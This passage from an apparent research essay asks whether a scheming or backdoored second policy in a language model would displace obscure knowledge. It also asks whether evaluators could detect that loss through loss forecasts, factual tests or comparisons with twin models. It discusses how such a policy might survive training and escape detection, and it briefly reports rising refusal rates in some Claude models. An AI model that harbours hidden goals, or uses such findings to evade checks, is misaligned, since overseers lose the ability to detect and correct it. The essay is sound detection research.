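The two orders can agree even though they have different causes. Wang and Bagci found that tasks failed early when the intact model gave the right answer only a slightly higher probability than the most likely wrong one, because a little damage is enough to reverse a narrow lead. During training, the order depends on how much each piece lowers the loss. Frequent content tends to have a wide lead and to lower the loss a lot, but a rare fact that a model has learned very firmly could survive damage even if it lowers the loss very little.

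Many of these experiments also remove a third or half of the weights, while a second policy might need only a tiny fraction. At mild compression, where models kept at least 85% of their ability, Wang and Bagci could still predict the order of the losses, though less accurately. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that models sometimes recall more facts at lower precision. Such variation could easily hide the effect of a very small loss of capacity.

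### A policy that arises late

Training needs time to sort content by value, so a second policy that arose near the end of pretraining, or in a later stage, might overwrite whatever the nearby weights held. Michaud's model gives a rough estimate of how much worse this would be than displacing the least valuable content first. With a million pieces and the exponent the team measured for Pythia, α = 0.083, a piece chosen at random is worth on average about 28 times as much as the least valuable one. Random overwriting would raise the loss by about that much more, and part of the damage would be to common knowledge.

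With further training on ordinary text, the model would recover more useful knowledge and give up the least useful instead, just as common features recovered their neurons in Huang's simulations. Later stages of training mostly use conversations and tasks, so they would restore only the knowledge those require. Other knowledge would stay lost, whether or not it was obscure.

Damage spread thinly across the network tends to remove rare answers first, even without further training. Random noise had this effect in Wang and Bagci's experiments, and the models lost much the same facts as they did under compression, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 for the three methods. The effects of concentrated damage are less predictable. In other work that Wang and Bagci cite, the abilities a model lost depended on which component the researchers damaged.

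So a model that learned a second policy late in training would still lose mainly obscure knowledge if the policy changed many weights slightly or if training on ordinary text continued. If the policy overwrote one part of the network at the very end, the model could lose anything stored there.

### A policy that takes over shared components

A second policy could also take over components that common tasks need. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A small set of heads finds the right name and raises its score.

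The researchers switched off some of these heads in Pythia models until their direct contribution to the right name's lead had fallen by 0.5 logits (a model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities). In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, but in the model with 12 billion, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Part of the reason is that other heads in the small model normally lower the right name's score, and do so less when the signal weakens, while the large model has little of this suppression to reduce.

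Copying names from earlier in a text is useful almost everywhere, so a policy that disabled these heads would raise the loss on common text, and more so in a large model. Ordered displacement would therefore fail at first. Training would then strongly favor restoring the ability, either by taking the heads back or by building replacements from less valuable parts of the network. If it built replacements, the lasting increase in loss would again be on marginal content. Gupta's team tested only one type of sentence and did not retrain the damaged models, so the experiment shows only the immediate damage on that type.

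The policy might instead share a component without disabling it, adding a little interference to everything the component does. The model would then predict many kinds of text slightly worse, including common ones, without losing any particular fact.

### A policy that reuses what the model already has

A schemer needs to recognize training, foresee the consequences of its actions and plan. Ordinary text and later training already reward these abilities. If the second policy reused them, it would need extra storage only for its goal and the conditions under which it acts. Jin and colleagues conjecture that one compact set of weights serves many tasks, which would make this reuse more plausible, but they tested only simple tasks.

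Suppose the extra part took 1,000 parameters. Storing a birth city that appears about 100 times in training takes eight parameters, so the extra part would displace about 125 such facts. If training had time to sort facts by usefulness, the displaced ones would be among the least useful the model knew, so the model would still lose obscure knowledge, but very little of it. If the policy needed no storage of its own, premise 2 would not apply.

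### A model with a separate memory for facts

Some recent designs give a model a separate memory, which could change what the rest of the network gives up when capacity is short. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, Engram, from researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek. A fixed formula uses the last few tokens to select entries from a large table. The network then controls how much of the retrieved information enters its computation, based on the wider context. Looking up an entry takes the same amount of computation however large the table is.

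Cheng's team added the table to mixture-of-experts models without changing the total number of parameters or the computation per token. The loss was lowest when about 20% to 25% of the parameters not in use for a given token went to the table and the rest to the experts. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 nats. Giving the table 60% of those parameters worked about as well as having no table.

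At 27 billion parameters, the version with a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and 3.0 points higher on a programming test. On a test of finding several items in a long text, its score rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. The researchers argue that an ordinary network uses its early layers to piece together names and set phrases, and that the table takes over this work, leaving the network more capacity for reasoning and distant context.

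The second policy would probably still be stored in the network, because choosing behavior across situations takes computation that a table of short phrases cannot supply. The table could, however, hold a trigger phrase for a backdoor using almost no capacity. The policy would then compete with what remains in the network, which would include fewer names and phrases and more long-range patterns and rare skills. It need not raise the loss any more than it would without the table, because at the best split, moving a few parameters between the table and the experts barely changes the loss, so a parameter is worth about the same in either place. But less of the increase would come from losing obscure knowledge.

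How far facts move into the table is uncertain. A novelist's name is short enough to select an entry, and that entry might carry information about the birthplace, but Cheng's team did not test facts that obscure. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) describes a way to weaken the memory's contribution at chosen layers while leaving the rest of the computation fixed. Using this method on questions that range from well-known to obscure facts could show which facts the table holds. A search tool added after training would not have the same effect as the table, because training would already have divided up the network's capacity without it, and obscure facts would still be at the margin of what the network can store.

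## How strongly training would penalize the loss of obscure knowledge

When a second policy displaces obscure facts, the average loss rises by

increase in loss = M × f × s

M is the number of displaced facts, f is how often each one comes up per token of training text, and s is the extra surprise each time, in nats.

Suppose a policy displaces a million facts of 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, each. (The 10 bits cover only what the model could not have guessed from the context.) At 1 bit per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts with 100 exposures, these facts fill ten million parameters. If each comes up once in 10^12 tokens, the increase is

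10^6 × 10^-12 × 6.9 ≈ 7 × 10^-6 nats per token

Knowing a million facts that each come up once in 10^10 tokens lowers the average loss by 7 × 10^-4 nats. A single rare skill that saves 0.5 nats on one token in 100,000 lowers it by 5 × 10^-6 nats, nearly as much as knowing a million facts that each come up once in 10^12 tokens.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Under the corrected scaling formula, ending a 15-trillion-token run about 0.06% early raises the loss by 7 × 10^-6 nats, and ending it about 6% early raises it by 7 × 10^-4 nats.

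### How rare a stored fact can be

The cost cannot shrink without limit, because a model has to see a fact often enough to learn it in the first place. If learning takes k exposures in a run of D tokens, any fact the model has stored comes up at least k/D times per token, so

increase in loss ≥ M × s × k/D

The table compares three frequencies with the length of Chinchilla's run and of a 15-trillion-token run:

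| Frequency of each fact | Appearances in 1.4 trillion tokens | Appearances in 15 trillion tokens | Cost of losing a million facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10^12 tokens | 1.4 | 15 | 7 × 10^-6 nats |
| Once in 10^11 tokens | 14 | 150 | 7 × 10^-5 nats |
| Once in 10^10 tokens | 140 | 1,500 | 7 × 10^-4 nats |

A fact that appears once in 10^12 tokens is probably too rare for a model to learn. Even in the longer run, of 15 trillion tokens, the model would see it only 15 times. The largest BLOOM model answered some questions that had only about ten relevant documents in its training data, but it probably guessed some of those answers. If learning a fact takes 100 exposures, the rarest facts a model can learn from 15 trillion tokens appear about once in 150 billion tokens, and losing a million of them would raise the loss by at least 4.6 × 10^-5 nats. The figure of 7 × 10^-6 would apply to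 a run of 100 trillion tokens, or to a model that learns from fewer exposures.

This limit isn't sharp, since a model may learn part of a fact. If it has stored only 2 of the 10 bits, forgetting them adds a fifth as much loss each time the fact comes up, but frees only a fifth as much room. A policy that needs ten million parameters then has to displace five times as many facts, so the total added loss is the same.

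The scaling formula gives another estimate, which does not depend on what the displaced content is. These are the increases in loss it predicts for a network with ten million fewer parameters:

| Model size | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^-5 nats |
| 70 billion parameters | 4 × 10^-6 nats |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 × 10^-7 nats |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a penalty close to the minimum for losing a million facts in a 15-trillion-token run. The model's last ten million parameters could plausibly hold facts that are barely common enough to learn. For a trillion-parameter model, the formula gives a penalty several hundred times smaller than that minimum. Perhaps a model that large has already stored most of the facts that appear often enough to learn, so a second policy would displace something less valuable or nothing at all. But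 applying the formula to a 0.001% change in the size of such a model is a long extrapolation.

### How gradient descent responds to a small cost

Training updates the weights after each batch of text. A batch of ten million tokens would contain about 10 uses of the displaced facts if each fact comes up once in 10^12 tokens, and about 1,000 if each comes up once in 10^10. The facts as a group would therefore affect almost every update, even though any particular fact would be absent from nearly every batch.

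Chance differences between batches are much larger than this effect. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats (an assumed figure), the average loss of a batch varies by about 8 × 10^-4 nats, more than 100 times the smaller increase in loss. Over 15 trillion tokens, though, the random error in the average falls to 6.5 × 10^-7 nats, less than a tenth of that increase.

The effect on a single weight builds up in the same way. After T updates, a consistent push of size c moves the weight by cT, while random pushes of size σ typically move it by only σ√T. The consistent push dominates once T exceeds (σ/c)². If the random pushes are 1,000 times larger, this happens after a million updates, and a run of 15 trillion tokens has 1.5 million updates. This is a simplification, because developers make the updates smaller toward the end of training and other consistent pushes may oppose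 this one.

A small increase in loss can therefore matter over a long training run, but training may not push against the second policy at all. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss on the current batch, and does not compare the network with one that lacks the policy.

Picture a neuron that belongs to the second policy and switches on only when the model detects an opportunity to defect. The gradient for each of its outgoing weights is the neuron's activity multiplied by an error signal, so it is zero while the neuron is off. When a displaced fact comes up, the model predicts it badly, and the update changes the neurons that were active and leaves this one alone. A network that held facts there instead would have a lower loss, but no series of small downhill steps leads to it. (Many networks use smoother neurons that never switch off completely,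 and then the gradient is very small rather than zero.)

If the neuron is also active on ordinary text, the facts and the policy compete for the same weights. Each use of a displaced fact shifts the weights slightly toward predicting it. Even if each fact is used only once per trillion tokens, a 15-trillion-token run contains 15 million such shifts across all the displaced facts, which could erase the policy unless something else in training restores it. But the network might instead keep the policy and make room for the facts by losing other content of little value.

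Weight decay would weaken a hidden policy even if the policy displaced no facts. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both common values, each update shrinks every weight by 0.003%. A weight that nothing restores loses 95% of its size in 100,000 updates. A policy stored in separate, inactive weights would therefore fade during a long run.

To survive training, a hidden second policy would have to arise late or use weights that training keeps restoring for another purpose. Predicting text could be such a purpose, because novels and news reports describe many schemers whose behavior a model has to predict.

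### Carlsmith's estimate of the cost of scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith instead estimates how much extra reasoning scheming requires. A schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its goals, and to check whether it has an opportunity to escape or take over. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime and hide the evidence. Carlsmith thinks the basic decision to perform well could be easy. Checking for a real opportunity would be harder if developers monitored the model closely and set traps for it. Sabotage would require more reasoning, but a schemer could avoid it by behaving well until an obvious opportunity came.

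Carlsmith makes a rough estimate using a hypothetical model that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If deciding to perform well takes at least ten of those steps, the decision uses around 0.1% of the computation that could have gone to the task.

Scheming might also save some storage. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on one simpler to represent than the intended goal. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The extra reasoning that scheming requires therefore seems to use more resources than storing the more complicated intended goal, though Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

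The scaling formula can convert both numbers into nats. A trillion-parameter model's loss would be about 10^-5 nats higher if it had 0.1% fewer parameters, and about 10^-8 nats higher if it had 0.0001% fewer. Treating lost computation as lost parameters is crude, but it suggests that the reasoning would raise the loss about as much as forgetting a million facts that each come up once in 10^12 tokens.

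The reasoning would be less of a burden if the model could do it in parallel with the task, or store the conclusion instead of working it out each time. But Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion may take up parameters. Training might also keep the stored habit of performing well and remove the goal that led to it.

A schemer might also do its tasks slightly worse because it cares about something else. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for an eventual payment and the other for love of the work. The one who loves the work would probably develop better habits. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

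### Slack

How strongly training would penalize the loss of obscure knowledge depends on slack, which Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* describes as the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. A firm has little slack if it fires anyone who falls behind in making profits, and a lot if its employees only sometimes have to earn money.

Pretraining seems to Carlsmith to have less slack than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the more successful responses more likely. Developers might reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

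Even so, Carlsmith thinks a difference of 0.1% of computation could easily be "in the noise" compared with other choices, such as how early developers stop training. The scaling formula supports this, since stopping a 15-trillion-token run 0.1% early would raise the loss by about 10^-5 nats, about as much as the extra reasoning would.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods. If the result of training depends heavily on the path training takes, a goal that appears early may survive even though it increases the loss.

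Some critics of the report think it underrates the case against schemers. They argue that every extra computation constrains the weights that carry it out, so fewer settings of the weights produce a schemer than produce a model that simply does its task. Others reply that a long-term goal might save storage, because the model could use it to work out how to do well in training instead of storing many details. The critics answer that working out those details requires circuits, which also take up weights.

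Another objection is that gradient descent does not find the lowest loss a network could reach. Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling. A small network can reach a lower loss through distillation than through training on text alone, so ordinary training must miss better weights. Training that misses these improvements could also fail to remove a second policy that raises the loss by 10^-5 nats. For the same reason, even if scheming slightly lowered the loss, that would be poor evidence that training produces schemers.

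Developers could deliberately make a hidden second policy hurt a model's performance more. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation and making traps harder to tell from real opportunities. These measures would also have to leave the model competitive at its ordinary work.

### What reinforcement learning selects

The later stages of training rarely reward knowledge of obscure facts. Suppose a model needs the displaced facts so rarely that losing them lowers its success rate from 80% to 79.999%. Detecting that difference would take more than a billion attempts.

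The design of reinforcement learning further weakens the pressure to retain obscure knowledge. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, generates several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. All the responses come from the same network, so if it lacks a fact, none will state it except by a lucky guess, and there is usually no better response to reinforce.

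Unlike a lost fact, a displaced skill may still work some of the time. The less reliable model in the earlier 100-token example still completed 37% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning on that task would have plenty of successes to learn from and could restore the skill, while facts with the same effect on pretraining loss would probably stay lost.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Applied to a model's responses, it is

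change in average trait = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω × Δz]

Here z measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely. E is the average over the responses the model gave before the update. Δz is any change in z for the same response, which is zero for traits visible in the response itself. Suppose 10% of responses show a trait and an update makes each of them 5% more likely. The share rises to 10.5%, and the covariance is 0.005.

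The equation shows how training can spread a trait that it does not reward. Soubki and colleagues first tested this on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a response's quality, but traits correlated with high quality became more common and traits correlated with poor quality became rarer. If no response showed a trait, its frequency could not change.

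They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, an answer suggested by the user, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Still, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess, so agreeing with the user had been correlated with correct answers during training. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

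By the same logic, if a second policy never affects the model's responses in training, reward has no variation to act on, so this kind of selection neither strengthens nor weakens the policy. If the policy does affect responses, its spread depends on how those responses score. Any facts it displaced are missing from all the responses, so their loss barely affects how the responses compare. These experiments used small models and visible traits, and did not test how updates for other behavior might damage a hidden policy's weights.

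*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, to find which of them produce misaligned traits. Van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

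Varied training may favor dispositions that work on many kinds of task. Suppose a run covers 100 kinds of task, with 1,000 updates for each. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by 1,000 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced by all 100,000. If the habit carries over between tasks and earns more reward than the tricks, it could become common even if it was rare at first.

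Experiments on this habit, called reward-seeking, have given different results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading shifted toward what its grader preferred by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the original model. They concluded that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce their result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Like the original study, this one used invented documents to teach the model what its grader and other authorities wanted, then checked whom it tried to please. The effect did not appear.

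A reward-seeker may have no aims beyond its current task, so reward-seeking differs from scheming. But if reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition that earns more reward, the extra reward could easily outweigh an increase of 10^-5 nats in pretraining loss.

### Training text without the long tail

Developers may also decide that the rarest facts are not worth learning, and train on synthetic text and reasoning problems instead. The frequency f of those facts then falls to zero, and training no longer penalizes a model for not knowing them. Lin and colleagues' method of training only on selected tokens could have the same effect.

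This doesn't necessarily reduce the loss a second policy would add. If the facts were never in the training text, the model hasn't stored them, so the policy can't displace them. A model that is still capacity-bound would have to give up something more valuable to make room for the policy. If the least common facts left in the text came up once in 10^10 tokens instead of once in 10^12, losing a million of them would raise the loss by 100 times as much. But if removing the rarest facts left capacity unused, the policy could occupy it without displacing anything.

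Conditions would be better for a second policy if developers dropped the tail only in the last part of pretraining. The model would still hold obscure facts from the earlier text, but overwriting them would not raise the loss on the remaining text, and the model would not relearn them from that text.

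## Whether the missing knowledge could be noticed

Evaluators might notice that obscure knowledge is missing even if training barely penalizes its absence. They could compare the model's total loss with a forecast made from smaller models, or give the model a closed-book test of obscure facts. They could also compare it with a model that developers trained in the same way and know to lack the second policy. Each test works only if evaluators can distinguish the policy's effect from ordinary variation between models.

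Most of the examples below assume that the policy takes up 1% or 10% of the model's capacity, which makes it easier to detect than a realistic policy might be. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 1% is 700 million parameters, 70 times the size of the ten-million-parameter policy in the earlier estimates.

### Total loss against a forecast

Under the corrected scaling formula, a 70-billion-parameter model's loss would rise by about 0.0003 nats if the model had 1% less capacity, and by about 0.003 nats if it had 10% less. Developers would need to know very precisely what the loss should have been to notice either increase.

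Developers forecast the loss of large models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, some with 10,000 times less compute. The Marin team, which publishes its models openly, did the same for Delphi, a set of models of many sizes trained with one recipe. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team's forecast for the largest model, with 25 billion parameters, was within 0.2% of the actual loss. For a loss of 2 to 3 nats, an error of 0.2% is 0.004 to 0.006 nats, more than ten times the effect of losing 1% of capacity.

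Other forecasts have been less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average, and a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149. The best method, which used a neural network to correct the formula, missed by 0.009 on average and by 0.032 on the largest run. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) predicted the loss of a model less than twice as large as any used for the fit. The typical error was still 0.017 nats with Hoffmann's formula and 0.006 with the Skaling formula.

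One reason for these errors is that very different curves can fit the same small runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for other curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure had found. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for such extrapolations.

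Errors in the small runs also carry over into the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that, for a simple power law, the logarithm of the predicted loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured ones, and that runs far from the middle of the range get large weights. Suppose there are five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the forecast is for a model with 100 times the compute of the largest. The weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Even if the formula is exactly right, when each run's reducible loss is off by 1% at random, the forecast will typically be off by 1.3%, or 0.002 nats for a reducible loss of 0.157 nats.

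Even a perfect forecast might not reveal the missing knowledge. If the smaller models it was based on had also developed second policies, the forecast would already include part of the resulting increase in loss.

### How many questions a factual test would need

Accuracy on Li's obscure questions rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If displacement has the same effect as making the model smaller, losing a share x of its capacity costs

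points lost = 15.9 × log10(1/(1 − x))

This gives 0.07 points for a loss of 1% and 0.73 points for a loss of 10%.

Suppose that evaluators give two models separate random samples of n questions, and that each model answers about 75% correctly. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/n), or √(0.375/n). If evaluators accept a difference d as real only when it is at least two standard errors, they need

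n = 4 × 0.375/d²

This is about 3 million questions per model with d = 0.0007, and about 28,000 with d = 0.0073. With that many questions, chance would still leave the measured difference below the threshold half the time. Detecting the loss in 84% of cases would take 2.25 times as many questions, or about 7 million and 64,000 respectively.

Asking both models the same questions reduces these numbers, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The 0.375 in the formula becomes the share of questions that only one model answers correctly.

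It also helps to choose questions near the edge of what the model knows. On the fourth of Li's seven tiers, accuracy rises by 29.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, nearly twice the average. The table shows how many questions evaluators would need, assuming 50% accuracy on the fourth tier and 75% elsewhere:

| Questions | To detect a 1% loss of capacity | To detect a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
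| Separate samples | 3.1 million | 28,000 |
| Same questions, models differ on 10% of them | 830,000 | 7,600 |
| Same questions, models differ on 2% of them | 166,000 | 1,500 |
| Separate samples from tier 4 | 1.2 million | 10,800 |
| Same tier 4 questions, models differ on 20% of them | 476,000 | 4,300 |

Li's test has 1,311 usable questions. With separate samples of that size, evaluators could detect a difference of about 3.4 points or more, and a 3.4-point drop corresponds to losing nearly 40% of a model's parameters. A ten-million-parameter policy in an 8-billion-parameter model would lower the score by less than 0.01 points, and detecting a drop that small would take about 200 million questions per model.

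Evaluators might need far fewer questions if they aimed them better. Suppose a model of this kind has an even chance of storing each of ten million facts, and a second policy displaces one million of the five million it would have stored. Accuracy on this group falls from 50% to 40%, and evaluators could detect the drop with about 200 questions per model. If the group contained a billion facts, the same policy would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and evaluators would need 2 million questions. The difficulty is therefore finding the facts at the margin. Li's tiers are too coarse for this, because the models that separate them differ in size by a factor of four or more.

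### Refusals, thinking and training data

A larger sample does not remove other differences between the models. Li's scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the whole drop would correspond to losing more than 80% of the model's parameters.

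Letting a model reason before answering made little difference on average, but the effect on individual models ranged from an 11.0-point drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a 17.3-point gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evaluators who compared two models with reasoning on for only one could easily mistake its effect for missing knowledge.

The score also depends on the training data. Li compared how well models knew different kinds of fact about equally prominent subjects. Models knew journals' founding years about 20 points better than the journals' prominence predicted, and knew the founding years of towns and other places 31 points worse. Li's explanation is that bibliographies are full of information about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. A developer who filtered out such pages could lower the score without changing the model's capacity.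 If a tenth of the questions were about towns and accuracy on them fell by 30 points, the total would fall by 3 points, as much as if the model had lost about 35% of its parameters.

Developers could avoid the problems with refusals and reasoning by testing the model right after pretraining and measuring the probability it gives to each correct answer. Differences in training data and chance variation between training runs would remain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between seeds was about twice as large. Asking more questions would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between seeds.

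### Comparing the model with a twin

Using the same data and later training for both models removes most of these differences and leaves mainly the variation between seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three different samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of their losses ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats, depending on the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found a larger standard deviation, 0.0082 nats, for models with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens. The variation was nearly as large when they changed only the starting weights or only the order of the data, so having the twins share just one of these would help little.

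If s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the extra loss from the policy, a two-standard-error threshold requires

runs of each kind = 8 × (s/δ)²

If s is 0.001 nats for a 70-billion-parameter model, detecting a 1% reduction in capacity (δ = 0.0003 nats) would take about 90 runs with the policy and 90 without it. A 10% reduction might show up with one run of each kind, but detecting a policy that raised the loss by 10^-5 nats would take 80,000 of each. If s were 0.0002 nats, four runs of each kind would be enough to detect the 1% reduction.

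Few developers could afford to train a large model many times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats varying the seed as too expensive at large scale and instead measures how much scores vary among the last checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of a single run. But checkpoints from one run share most of their training history, so they may differ less than models trained separately with different seeds.

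Comparisons of smaller models can be quite precise. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for each method and model size. At 3.1 billion parameters, its results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.0025 nats from one method. The scaling formula predicts that losing 10% of capacity at that size would raise the loss by 0.009 nats, which such a comparison should detect. Losing 1% would raise it by 0.0008 nats, which the comparison would probably miss.

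Evaluators with only one twin could also mistake an outlier training run for the effect of a second policy. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

Benchmark scores also vary between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points on a set of tests. With that much variation, detecting a 0.07-point difference would take about 100 runs of each kind, however many questions the tests included. Modified models trained with the same three seeds scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher than their ordinary counterparts. Matching seeds may therefore cancel some of the noise, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

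Researchers can easily know that a twin lacks the second policy if they planted the policy themselves, as with a backdoor, because they can leave the examples that teach it out of the twin's training data. This is much harder when scheming arises unintentionally, because a second run with the same data and methods might develop the same disposition, and the two models would then lack similar amounts of knowledge.

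### Which rare facts two ordinary runs share

Twins without a second policy probably differ in which rare facts they store. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) has the closest measurement. It compares the predictions of Pythia models that differed only in their seed, with five seeds for each size up to 410 million parameters. Predictions for common tokens became similar, but predictions for rare tokens ended up further apart than before training, when every model gave all tokens roughly equal probabilities.

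The larger models in the study became more alike late in training, while the smallest did not, so twins as large as current models might differ less. The measurements covered only 4,662 tokens and did not separate facts from other content, but they fit Ravanbakhsh's evidence that two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models make partly different errors.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives similar evidence. The researchers took passages that a model had memorized, removed them from the training text, and trained new models on what remained. The new models could still complete some of the removed passages word for word. When the researchers repeated the training, the number of these passages stayed fairly stable, but the sets of passages overlapped only modestly from run to run.

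Evaluators should therefore compare how many rare facts the twins know, not which ones. In the earlier example with ten million marginal facts, suppose each run has an independent 50% chance of storing each fact. Two ordinary runs would then differ on about five million facts, but their totals would typically differ by only about 2,200. A policy that displaced a million facts would stand out in the total. Real totals would vary more, because a run that went slightly better than usual would gain many facts at once.

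Li's comparison of wrong answers can help show how closely two models are related. On obscure questions that both models got wrong, models built on the same weights gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time, while models from different companies hardly ever did. The comparison could help evaluators check whether a developer had made a supposed twin from the same base model, but not whether either model had a second policy.

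### Weight decay and rare tokens

An ordinary training setting can damage the tail much more than the average loss suggests. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different amounts of weight decay. They calculated the usual average loss and a second average that counts each distinct token once. The table gives both, along with accuracy averaged in the second way:

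| Weight decay | Usual average loss | Loss, each token counted once | Accuracy, each token counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 nats | 0.066 nats | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising weight decay from zero to the strongest setting in the table increased the usual loss by 0.017 nats and the loss that counts each distinct token once by 0.097 nats. Loss rose mainly on rare tokens, including those that appeared only one to three times in the training text, and hardly changed on the most common ones.

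Pinto and colleagues describe the damage as silent, which is true for a developer who trains one model and has nothing to compare it with. But the loss rose by 0.017 nats, which is large next to the variation of about 0.001 between their seeds, so comparing total losses would have shown that something was wrong, though not where. The accuracy figures support their point better. Accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point while the loss on the same scale more than doubled, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong could miss most of the damage.

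The smaller models also went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times, whereas large models usually see most of their text only once or a few times. The losses are for text the smaller models had trained on, so they mostly measure how well the models memorized it. The results also concern rare tokens, which are not the same as rare facts.

The later paper *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* found that when training text is scarce and models see it many times, the best weight decay is 30 times the usual amount. That result is based on total loss, which does not show what happened to rare tokens. Stronger decay could even help with rare tokens in new text by keeping the model from memorizing particular passages.

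More detailed measurements of loss could show changes that are not visible in the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict benchmark accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, and its forecasts were better than those based on average loss. To look for displaced knowledge, evaluators could collect passages that state obscure facts and track the loss only on the words that complete those facts.

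### Other causes of a gap

Evaluators who found that a model lacked obscure knowledge would still not know why. Badhe and colleagues list many ordinary causes. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, may split rare names into many pieces that are harder to learn. Training on human preferences can teach a model to avoid obscure questions. Common methods of generating text discard unlikely tokens, which can remove a correct answer that the model has stored. Strong weight decay, filtered data or a shorter training run could also leave a gap.

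The more common these ordinary causes are, the less suspicion a gap should raise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a second policy large enough to cause a noticeable gap, and that ordinary causes produce a similar gap in 20% of the others. A model with a gap would then have about a 5% chance of having the policy. If a good set of twins ruled out enough ordinary causes to reduce the 20% to 2%, the chance would be about 34%.

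A model with no gap could still have a second policy, since a policy that relied on existing abilities or spare capacity would leave hardly any gap.
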